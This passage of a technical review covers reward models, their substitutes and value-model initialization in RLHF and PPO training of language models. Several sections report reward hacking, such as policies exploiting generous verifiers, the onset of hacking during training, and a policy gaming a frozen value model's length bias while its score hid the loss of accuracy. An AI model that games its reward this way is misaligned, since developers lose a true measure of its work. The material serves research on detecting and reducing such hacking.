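Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which the scores differ within a group. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too generously and 0.77 for those that scored too harshly. On a second implementation, the values were 0.57 and 0.18. For a generous verifier with $s=0.2$ and $u=0.6$, the predicted loss is 0.22 using the first implementation's coefficient and 0.07 using the second's. The test correctly identified generous verifiers as the more dangerous kind, but it did not reliably estimate the size of the loss.

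The policy's ability also affected the result. When Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8B model, started at a true reward of 0.672, a generous verifier did almost no damage (0.017). After more fine-tuning on examples, the same model started at 0.764 and the damage was 0.087. This is direct evidence that a more capable policy of the same size can exploit a fixed verifier more, but it comes from a single comparison.

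Predicting when hacking will take over is harder. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of sampled responses are hacks, and tries to predict it before training. The policy's initial hacking rate should help, but the policy changes during training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a method for choosing which responses to check looked better on samples from frozen policies but gave worse results in actual training.

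The training record contains only the weak evaluator's verdicts, so trusted checks during training are the only way to tell whether correctness has started to fall. These checks need not cover every response. In the same study's programming experiments, a stronger verifier started with responses that had passed when most others in their group had failed, which suppressed hacking with half as many checks.

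## Substitutes for a larger reward model

A larger reward model requires a larger pretrained model, which a team may not have or be able to afford to run. The team can instead try to get better rewards from small models by combining several of them, retraining one on the policy's latest responses, having one judge each response many times, or pretraining one differently. Two other methods use a weak model's labels or comments to train a stronger model. How well each method works depends on which errors it can reduce. Averaging removes random errors fairly easily, but errors that come from the training data tend to remain.

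### Ensembles of small reward models

For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a team in Cambridge and London trained five copies of a small reward model on the same comparisons. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. The team combined the copies' scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ for a response in three ways:

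$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in advantage estimation.) Suppose the five scores are 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.3. The mean is 1.5, so the one copy that overrates the response still raises its reward. The minimum is 0.9. The variance is 0.82, so with $\lambda=0.5$, the best setting in the best-of-n tests, the third formula gives 1.09.

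The experiments used a 1.4B policy, a 7B gold reward model and proxies of 7M, 44M and 1.3B. In one version, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With 44M proxies and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the ensembles ended about 30% above the average single reward model with clean labels and up to 75% above it with noisy ones. Best-of-n overoptimized the mean when the labels were noisy, but never the minimum or the variance-penalized score.

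Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum of the copies' rewards or penalizing their variance reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and lost a lot of gold reward. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the copies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving toward responses on which the copies disagreed.

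An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory and compute of one, but each model needs only fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining a larger model. Going from three models to four helped noticeably, and a fifth added little. Ensembles still helped at 1.3B, where the reward model was almost as large as the policy, so they add to the benefit of a larger reward model.

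None of the three formulas can correct an error that all the copies make. Write each score as

$$R_i=R^*+b+e_i$$

where $R^*$ is the true quality, $b$ is the error that the copies share on this response, and $e_i$ is copy $i$'s own independent error, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $k$ copies shrinks their own errors to $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ and leaves $b$ as it was. Taking the lowest of five scores subtracts about $1.16\sigma$ on average, if the errors are normally distributed, however large $b$ is. The variance doesn't contain $b$ at all, because $b$ cancels when one subtracts the mean. If $b=3$ and $\sigma=0.1$, every copy overrates the response by about 3 points, and their close agreement makes the score look trustworthy.

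Reward models trained from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons probably share many errors, including any bias toward long answers. Experiments that simulate labeling mistakes by flipping labels at random may therefore slightly overstate the benefit of ensembles, because random flips make the models disagree, whereas people's mistakes are often systematic.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later tested ensembles whose members should share fewer errors. They trained a new reward model on new responses in each of four rounds and combined it with those from earlier rounds. With 70M reward models, averaging their scores worked no better than using the newest model alone. With 160M models, both averaging and taking the minimum did much better, and by the fourth round they came close to the best method in the study. Ensembles may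 therefore need members that are each reasonably good, which would limit how far they can substitute for a larger reward model.

### Retraining on the policy's new responses

The best method was to collect more data. In iterated RLHF, the current policy writes pairs of responses, people or a gold model label them, and the developer trains a new reward model on the labels. The policy then trains against that reward model, and the cycle repeats. Each round gives the reward model examples of what the policy currently writes.

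The RL formula of Gao and colleagues leads to a prediction of how much this should help. One long run to distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ earns $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Split the same distance into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, each with a new reward model, and add up the gains:

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta\,d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. The table uses the same made-up coefficients as before, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, and a total distance of $d=7.39$, at which a single run has lost its entire gain.

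| Rounds | Distance $d$ per round | KL per round (nats) | Gold reward per round | Total gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.69 | 13.7 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 3.4 | 1.28 | 5.12 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 7.68 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds another 2.56 points. Retraining helps here only by reducing the losses that $\beta$ describes. It doesn't change the part of the gap that comes from noise, which Gao and colleagues connect with $\alpha$.

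The derivation assumes that distances add up across rounds, which is plausible because $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps in their runs. It also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round, which is much less plausible. That would require each new reward model to be as good for the improved policy as the first one was for the original, and the policy to have as much left to gain in every round. Ten rounds, each stopped at its peak, would then yield ten times the peak reward of one round. The formula also probably fails at short distances, so splitting a run into more and more rounds can't keep helping.

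Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410M policy and a 7B gold model, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round. The best version pooled all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from its original fine-tuned weights each round. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward of the first-round policy fell below zero, while that of the fourth-round policy stayed positive. But the gains became small after three rounds, whereas constant coefficients would have made the fourth round as valuable as the first. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth round.

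The experiment tests the formula only indirectly, because a policy that restarts every round doesn't accumulate distance across rounds. The version closest to the formula kept training the previous round's policy, and it did worst. It overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold reward did not get above zero in the third or fourth. Under the formula, splitting a run helps because each round stops early. Here every round lasted 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty, so the policy had probably overoptimized before it got a new reward model. A compromise that started each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights improved steadily, but runs that had overoptimized badly still didn't recover.

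Some of the improvement from pooling comes from having more data, since the pool had grown to four times its original size by the last round. Fresh data must matter too, because reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first-round model. The reward models trained on pooled data beat them most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

At this small scale, four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU. In practice, the main expense would be new human labels in every round. Those labels also limit what retraining can fix, because if people prefer confident wrong answers, the new reward model will learn the same preference from the new comparisons. A larger reward model still helped, with 160M models doing better than 70M ones throughout.

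### Many judgments from one model

A generative reward model can reach different verdicts when it judges the same responses several times, whereas a conventional reward model always gives a response the same score. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM-27B to make use of this variation. For each prompt, the model writes principles for judging the responses, then a critique based on those principles, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each response. They first trained it to imitate sampled judgments that had picked the right response, then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

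To use more computation, the program samples $k$ judgments, shuffles the order of the responses each time, and adds up the scores. With 32 judgments, a response's total can range from 32 to 320, so ties become rare. A second 27B model, the meta reward model, can also rate each judgment's reliability, and the program then counts only the half rated more reliable.

| Reward model | Judgments | Average accuracy on four test sets |
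|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 1 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 8 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 32 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with meta reward model | 8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with meta reward model | 32 | 72.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | single score | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 71.3 |

A single judgment scores higher, at 69.9, if the model always writes its most likely next token instead of sampling. On RewardBench, 32 judgments from the 27B model did about as well as a similarly trained 671B model. At 2 bytes per parameter, the small model needs 54 GB of memory and the large one 1,342 GB. But the large one is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37B parameters for each token, so if the critiques are equally long, 32 judgments from the small model take about 23 times as much compute as one from the large model. Sampling therefore suits a team that is short of memory but not of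 compute. Eight judgments can run in parallel, so they need not take much longer than one.

Without the meta reward model, going from 8 judgments to 32 added only 0.4 points. This is roughly what one would expect if the judge repeats most of the remaining errors from one judgment to the next. A majority of nine verdicts is right 73% of the time on a pair where each verdict has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time where each has a 40% chance, so voting makes the judge worse on the pairs it tends to get wrong. The meta reward model helps because it can discard bad judgments instead of counting them. Longer reasoning is not an obvious alternative, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worse on a sample of 300 questions than a 236B model trained to write ordinary critiques.

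On questions whose answers a program can check, DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 with 32 judgments and the meta reward model, below the 66.7 of a conventional 27B reward model trained on compatible data. Liu and colleagues also did not train any policies with their reward model, and they concede that generating critiques is too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning. The gain in accuracy might not carry over to a trained policy, as the story-writing experiments showed.

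### Pretraining a reward model to tell policies apart

Human comparisons are scarce, so most of what a reward model knows comes from its pretraining as a language model. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, added a second stage of pretraining that needs no human labels. Their method, POLAR, samples responses to the same prompt from many different language models. The reward model sees two responses at a time and learns to give a higher score when both come from the same model:

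$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

where one model wrote $a_1$ and $a_2$ and another wrote $b$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with similarity in place of quality. A short fine-tuning stage then brings in human judgment. People rank three responses, and the reward model learns to score the best and second-best as more alike than the best and worst. During RLHF, it compares each of the policy's responses with a reference answer and rewards similarity.

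The team trained five models of 50M to 1B parameters and found that the loss on held-out data followed

$$L=0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters ($R^2=0.989$). Against training compute $C$, the fit was $L=2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$. The exponents are small: doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 2.9%, and ten times the parameters cuts it by 9.3%. The fit is impressively close, but it predicts how well the model tells policies apart, and the connection with the quality of a trained policy is indirect. The released 1.8B and 7B models had similar accuracy on human preferences, for example, yet the 7B model trained better policies.

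Both did better than much larger conventional reward models. The table shows each policy's average score on 20 benchmarks after PPO.

| Policy | Before RLHF | 72B conventional reward model | POLAR 1.8B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

The comparison gives POLAR an advantage, because its reward models saw a reference answer and the conventional ones did not. Dou and colleagues used a fourth policy, InternLM3 8B, to separate the effect of the reference answer from that of the rest of POLAR's method. This policy scored 56.5 before RLHF, and all the reward models in the test learned from the same human rankings.

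| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With a reference answer | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With a reference answer and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

At 7B, the reference answer accounts for 1.0 of the 3.5 points and the pretraining for the other 2.4. At 1.8B, they account for 1.9 and 3.2 points. The pretrained 1.8B model beat the 7B model that had the reference answer but no pretraining, so here pretraining helped more than a nearly fourfold increase in size. The gains did not come from imitating the reference answers directly, since supervised fine-tuning on them left this policy at 56.4.

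POLAR reduces the compute needed to run the reward model but requires more preparation. Developers have to sample a very large set of responses and pretrain the reward model on them, and every RLHF prompt needs a good reference answer. The remaining errors probably depend on those references. A response that is better than the reference but very different from it may get a low score, and the policy can be rewarded for copying the reference's flaws.

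### Strong reward models trained on weak labels

If a large pretrained model is available but good labels are not, a small reward model can supply the labels. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested how well this works. They split a preference dataset in half and trained a weak reward model on the original labels of the first half. It then gave each pair in the second half a probability $q$ that one response was better, and an 8B reward model learned to match that probability with its own prediction $p$:

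$$L=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

For comparison, the team trained another 8B model on the original labels. They then tested every model on the same dataset and on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama models, whose weak labeler had 1B parameters. The last column gives results for a modified method, described below.

| Trained on | Tested on | 1B labeler | 8B, original labels | 8B, weak labels | 8B, weak labels, anchored |
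|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 79.3 | 75.7 | 77.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 74.9 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 62.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 66.6 |

The 8B model usually outperformed the model that labeled its data. On UltraFeedback, training on weak labels closed 73% of the gap between the 1B labeler and an 8B model trained on the original labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the 8B model beat its labeler by only 0.6 points. When Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3, the 8B model did worse than its 1.7B labeler, scoring 72.7% on the same dataset compared with 75.7%.

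But the weak labels are only a small part of the problem. On unfamiliar datasets, the students scored 6.37 points lower on average than an 8B model trained directly on the target dataset. An 8B model trained on the original labels from a different dataset scored 5.22 points lower, so the weak labels account for the other 1.15. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and judges, and a reward model doesn't learn the preferences in one dataset from better labels in another.

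The modified method, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal activations on the response move away from those of the original pretrained model. It cut the average loss from weak labels to 0.23 points and added about 14% to training time in a representative run. It could do little about the 5.22 points, and in one Qwen case the student still did worse than its labeler on unfamiliar data. Llama reward models trained with ANCHOR picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses correctly 2.2 points more often than those trained with the plain method. Le and colleagues did not train policies with reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether a reward model trained on weak labels would stay reliable when a policy is optimized against it.

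### Comments instead of verdicts

A weak model that cannot pick the correct answer out of two may still detect that an answer skips a condition. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model as a critic whose comments guide a stronger policy.

The first experiment involved no training. The strong model answered, the weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. With a 3.8B critic, a 14B model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on the instruction-following test IFEval, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a 1.7B critic that could solve only 40% by itself raised an 8B model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems.

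The baseline answered without revising, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt and not from the comment. The team's tests suggest this is true on IFEval. Given sixteen tries, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of prompts without revision and on 90.8% with the critic. The figure was still 88.0% with comments chosen because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, such comments erased the gain, so the quality of the comments clearly mattered there.

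The training method, on-policy critique distillation, teaches the strong model to do without the comments. In each round, it writes eight answers to every prompt, the weak model comments on each, and the strong model revises. The program keeps a comment $f$ only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a check for relevance. The model then learns to predict each token of its original answer $y$ as it would have if it had seen the comment:

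$$L=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

with the second distribution held fixed. This gives the model feedback on every token.

On IFEval, the 14B policy's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, a 4B policy with a 1.7B critic improved from 38.2% to 42.7% at its best checkpoint, which is only about five more correct answers. Its last checkpoint scored 39.3%.

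The method requires an extra comment and an extra revision for every sampled answer. A more serious limitation is that the filter requires a way to check whether the revised answer is correct. Jin and colleagues motivate their work with tasks that a weak supervisor can't judge, but nobody could run the filter on those tasks. Where a correctness check exists, a developer could also use it directly as the reward for GRPO. Jin and colleagues don't report a comparison with that approach, or with a policy trained on the weak model's labels.

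## The value model: what its errors do and how it is initialized

Ensembles, retraining and extra pretraining are all meant to improve the reward, but PPO also needs a value model. Errors in the value model add noise to the update and, when λ is below 1, also bias it. That bias can be worst at the start of training, when the value model has barely changed from its initial weights.

### Why a wrong baseline leaves the average update unchanged

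A baseline that depends only on the prompt and the text so far leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues note in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). The proof is short. Write $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $b(s_t)$ for the baseline. Averaged over all the tokens that the policy might write next, the baseline contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[b(s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\big]=b(s_t)\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid s_t)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid s_t)}{\pi(y\mid s_t)}=b(s_t)\,\nabla\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid s_t)=b(s_t)\,\nabla 1=0$$

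The baseline doesn't depend on which token comes next, so it factors out of the sum. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the baseline doesn't change the average update. When γ and λ are both 1, the advantage is the actual return minus $V(s_t)$, and $V(s_t)$ is such a baseline. The average update is therefore correct however wrong the value model's predictions are.

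Single updates can still be very inaccurate. Suppose the policy writes token A 25% of the time, which leads to a reward of 1, and token B the rest of the time, which leads to a reward of 0. The correct value is then 0.25. The table shows the push on A's logit under three value predictions.

| Predicted value | Push if the policy writes A | Push if it writes B | Average push | Standard deviation |
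|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.22 |
| 5 | −3 | 1.25 | 0.1875 | 1.84 |

With a prediction of 5, writing the better token makes that token less likely. The average is still correct, but estimating it equally well takes 72 times as many samples as with the correct prediction. (The correct value isn't even the quietest baseline. In this example, a prediction of 0.75 would remove the noise altogether.)

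Now suppose the value model is accurate but the reward model wrongly gives B a score of 2. The average push on A becomes −0.1875. More samples only make the policy learn the wrong preference more reliably.

The proof covers plain policy gradients, and PPO differs from them slightly. The proof still holds exactly for PPO's first gradient step on a batch. On later steps, whether PPO clips a token depends on the sign of its advantage, so a bad baseline can also shift the average update. Many programs also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, so a noisy value model shrinks the useful part of the update.

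### What changes when λ is below 1

Collecting the terms in the GAE formula shows where the value model enters. If $n$ tokens follow token $t$, the final reward is $R$ and there is no KL penalty, then

$$A_t=\lambda^{n}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$$

The last term drops out on average, as before, but the predictions in the sum do not, because every later state contains token $t$. If the value model overrates everything that follows a certain phrase by 0.5 points, and 100 more tokens follow, then at λ = 0.95 the phrase's advantage is 0.497 too high. Below λ = 1, the value model therefore acts partly as a reward model, and the policy learns to write the phrase even though it does nothing for the final reward.

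How much it does so depends on length. The table shows $\lambda^n$, the share of the estimated return that comes directly from the real reward. The rest comes from the value model's predictions.

| Tokens still to come | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 52 | 7% | 59% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 100% |

The second row covers the first token of the longest Reddit summaries, where the real reward still has some direct weight. In a solution thousands of tokens long, the training signal for nearly every token depends on the value model alone.

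*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) points out that this decay also affects how the value model learns. (Long-CoT means long chains of thought, the reasoning written before an answer.) PPO programs commonly train $V(s_t)$ toward $A_t+V(s_t)$, so at λ = 0.95 the value model learns mostly from its own later predictions. If it learned each position separately, information about the real reward would travel back about 20 tokens per round of training and take about 400 rounds to reach the start of an 8,000-token solution. A neural network generalizes across positions, so it can learn faster than that, but the target still consists mostly of its own predictions. With λ = 1, the target at every position is the final reward.

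Their remedy is to train the value model with λ = 1 and compute the policy's advantages with λ = 0.95. The policy's update is unbiased only if the value model's predictions for later states are right on average, which training at λ = 1 makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. They argue that the method adds no bias to the policy gradient whatever the value model predicts, but their derivation removes only $V(s_t)$ and leaves the later predictions in place.

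Some bias can be worth accepting. With a pretrained value model, Yuan and colleagues' policy scored 41.3% on AIME problems at λ = 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99, but only 29.4% at 1, where the update is noisier. *VRPO* (2026) designs the value model to filter out noise in the reward, and reports better results than PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions. A value model can filter out such noise only if λ is below 1, because at λ = 1 its predictions cancel out of the average update.

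### The same network as a baseline and as a reward

Li and colleagues in effect tested directly how value errors differ from reward errors. They trained a 4B policy and a value model with PPO on competition mathematics, where a program checked about 563,000 answers. Then they froze the value model and kept training the policy, using the value model's prediction at the last token as the only reward.

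The value model distinguished correct answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.96 on responses from the policy at the end of the first stage. But it was biased against longer responses, and its scores had a correlation of −0.43 with length among responses to the same problem with the same outcome.

Under ordinary PPO with λ = 1, that bias could only add noise, but once the prediction was used as the reward, the policy could exploit the bias. In an early run with an older value model and no correction, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Held-out accuracy fell by 17 points, while the average score rose to 0.70 above the true solve rate.

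The team then estimated how the score changes with length among correct responses and among incorrect ones, and subtracted that trend. Four runs applied different amounts of this correction, and the table gives their accuracy on the 30 AIME 2026 problems. The policy started at 21.2%, and PPO with the checker peaked at 25.0%.

| Strength of the length correction | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in response length |
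|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| 56% | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |

The run with the highest peak also lost the most. By the end, its responses stated their answer 68 times on average, up from 1.8, and 91% never finished their reasoning. The average score stayed within 0.075 of the true solve rate on the training problems, so it was of little use as a warning. The run's peak of 29.2% is the best of many noisy evaluations. Correcting for that selection lowers it to 25.7%, which is still above the corrected peaks of the runs described next.

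Those runs turned the length-corrected score into a pass or a fail. A response that has already passed gains nothing from a higher score, which removes most of the incentive to drift. Response length stayed within 13% of its starting value for over 300 steps. One of the resulting policies averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the checker and 40.0% for the policy both started from. The frozen value model nearly matched the checker, but even the checker raised the average by only 1.8 points. As the policy changed, the frozen value model also passed more responses than the checker did, with the excess growing from at most 1 percentage point at first to about 5 points by step 300.

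### Measuring how good a value model is

Value models are usually compared by their explained variance. If $G_t$ is the actual return from token $t$ onward, then

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(G_t-V(s_t)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)}$$

where both variances run over all the tokens in a batch. Perfect predictions give 1 and any constant guess gives 0. There is no lower limit. At λ = 1 the advantage is $G_t-V(s_t)$, so the measure says directly how noisy the advantages are. At 0.75, their standard deviation is half what it would be without a value model. At −33.6, a figure from one of the runs below, it is 5.9 times as large.

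Constant offsets don't change explained variance, so a value model that is 3 points too high everywhere gets the same score as a correct one. At λ = 1, such an offset is harmless on average. When λ is below 1, it can affect response length, so the average error is worth checking too.

### Starting from the reward model

According to Shen and colleagues, the value model is typically initialized as a copy of the reward model, as in InstructGPT. This seems natural, because both models take a prompt and a response and output a number, and the reward model has already been trained to recognize good finished responses.

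The reward model isn't trained to score unfinished responses, because its loss ignores every output before the final token. Huang and colleagues found that these earlier outputs were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined. In the summary that got −4.87 at its first token and 0.65 at its last, the output becomes positive only at the question mark just before the end. The likely reason, according to Yuan and colleagues, is that a model trained to score complete responses gives incomplete ones low scores, and the earlier a response is cut off, the lower its score.

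A value model should instead predict the reward that the finished response will get. If the policy's responses usually score about 0.65, the right prediction after one token is about 0.65. A copy of that reward model predicts −4.87. At λ = 1, early tokens therefore get large positive advantages whether or not they were good choices. The second token, for example, gets an advantage of 5.52, while the end marker gets 0.41.

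At λ = 1 this adds a lot of noise but no preference for any particular length. Below 1 it favors stopping early. Suppose that the policy can end its response now or write another 100 tokens, and that both choices earn a final reward of 1. The value model predicts −4 for all unfinished text. Ending now has an advantage of 1 − (−4) = 5. Continuing has an advantage of

$$\lambda^{100}\times 1+(1-\lambda^{100})\times(-4)-(-4)=5\lambda^{100}$$

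which is 0.03 at λ = 0.95. The two choices are equally good, but the update favors ending by a factor of 169. In a real model the predictions rise as the text nears completion, so the preference is less extreme, but it points the same way. Anything that makes a response look finished sooner gets credit for it.

### Starting from the supervised policy

The alternative is to copy the supervised policy and replace its output layer with a new one that produces a single number. This doesn't require a reward model, so it suits tasks where a program checks the answer. It also makes the value model the same size as the policy, regardless of the reward model's size.

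The new output layer has random weights, so the first predictions are arbitrary. When Li and colleagues started this way, the explained variance was −32 and the average prediction was −5.5, although the rewards were all 0 or 1. They trained the value model alone for the first 30 steps. The average prediction reached the right level within about 20 steps, but learning which responses would succeed took longer, and explained variance reached about 0.55 only after 800 steps.

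A new output layer has not learned to give incomplete text lower scores, so its errors, unlike a reward model's, don't necessarily depend on how complete the response is. But an average of −5.5 is also far too low. This team used λ = 1, but with a λ below 1 that average could have encouraged the policy to end responses early, just as the −4 in the example does.

### Do the initial weights matter?

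Zheng and colleagues found that starting the value model from the reward model or from the supervised policy led to similar results. They trained 7B chat models on questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward model of the same size and a KL penalty. They ran their comparisons on a subset of the data and stopped once they had seen enough to compare methods, so they could have missed a difference that appears only late in training.

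Yuan and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a 32B model on competition mathematics using PPO with λ = 0.95 and a value model initialized from a reward model. Response length dropped sharply as soon as training began, and accuracy dropped with it. The reward came from a program that checks only the final answer and does not favor short responses, so they traced the problem to the advantages, which were higher for earlier tokens.

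They then pretrained the value model before training the policy. With λ = 1, it learned to predict the final rewards of responses generated by a fixed supervised policy. Its error fell quickly at first, as the predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly, as it learned which tokens made success more likely. After this pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on the AIME problems, GRPO scored 35.8%, and PPO with a pretrained value model and separate values of λ scored 41.9%.

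It is harder to say how much of that gain comes from the initial weights. An ablation that kept the pretraining but dropped the separate values of λ scored 29.4%. Three of its four published scores are identical to those of a run with λ = 1 for both models. If these are the same run, the runs that scored 5.6% and 29.4% differed in both the initial weights and the policy's λ. The cleanest evidence comes from varying only the amount of pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. These differences are large, but they come from single runs.

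The two findings can both be right, because the settings differ in ways that make a bad start more dangerous in the second. The most obvious difference is that a chat answer is much shorter than an 8,000-token solution, so the real reward carries more direct weight and the answer has less room to shrink. Zheng and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which held the policy near its starting point while the value model improved, whereas the mathematics runs had no penalty. Finally, a checker supplied the reward in the mathematics runs, so the reward model that provided the value model's initial weights was not used for scoring. Nothing ensured that its outputs were on the checker's scale of −1 to 1, so part of the initial error may have been a mismatch of scale.

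A temporary bias can also do permanent harm on long reasoning tasks. The policy in the mathematics runs had learned its reasoning format from only a few dozen examples. Once it stops writing long solutions, the value model has none to train on, and neither model has much chance to recover. A chat model that writes slightly shorter answers for a hundred steps can more easily return to its earlier length.

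Li and colleagues instead attribute instability on long reasoning tasks to large, noisy policy updates rather than to the value model. In 74 of their runs, 23 of the 29 that took several gradient steps on each batch failed, compared with 8 of the 45 that took only one. All seven runs with a checker and a single step per batch were stable. But they counted a run as failed when the randomness of the policy's output collapsed or grew out of control, not when responses got shorter. The runs also differed in reward, batch size and starting policy. None of these runs tested a value model that starts from a reward model at λ = 0.95, the case that collapsed. A single step per batch is still a sensible precaution with any value model, since it also avoids the clipping that makes the baseline proof inexact.

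### Warm-up and learning rates

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 122B parameters, 10B of them active, on much longer tasks in a Linux terminal, which can take 300 or more tool calls each. The value model has the same architecture as the policy. Training runs each task only once per step, so there is no group of attempts to average over, and the value model provides the only baseline.

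The team warmed up the value model in a separate run on about 14,600 other tasks. That run also trained the policy, but they kept only the value model. In the main run, the value model's explained variance never went below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run with no warm-up, it started at −33.6 and was negative in 30 of the 58 recorded steps. The comparison exaggerates the effect of warm-up, because the earlier run also used different tasks and rewarded only complete success, while the main run gave credit for every test passed.

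Yang and colleagues also give the value model a much higher learning rate than the policy. The rates they list differ by a factor of 15, although their introduction gives a factor of 30. The value model can take larger steps because it only has to fit known returns, whereas a large step in the policy changes the data that both models learn from. The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Policy | Task | Source of reward | Initial value model | Value learning rate ÷ policy learning rate |
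|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | chat answers | reward model | reward model or supervised policy | 3.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 32B | mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | answer checker | reward model, then pretrained | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | 4B | mathematics, up to 8,192 tokens | answer checker | supervised policy, new output layer | 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | 122B (10B active) | terminal work, 300 or more tool calls | number of tests passed | warmed up on other tasks | 15 |

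The PPO runs that collapsed had the lowest ratio, so their value models were also slow to unlearn their initial bias. A higher ratio might have prevented some of the damage, though no experiment tests this.

However, a better value model doesn't guarantee a better policy. In trial runs with a 27B model, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 lifted explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. Most attempts at the hard tasks earned zero reward, so even accurate predictions gave the policy nothing to learn from. The team concluded that the tasks and the reward needed work, and then began giving credit for partial success.

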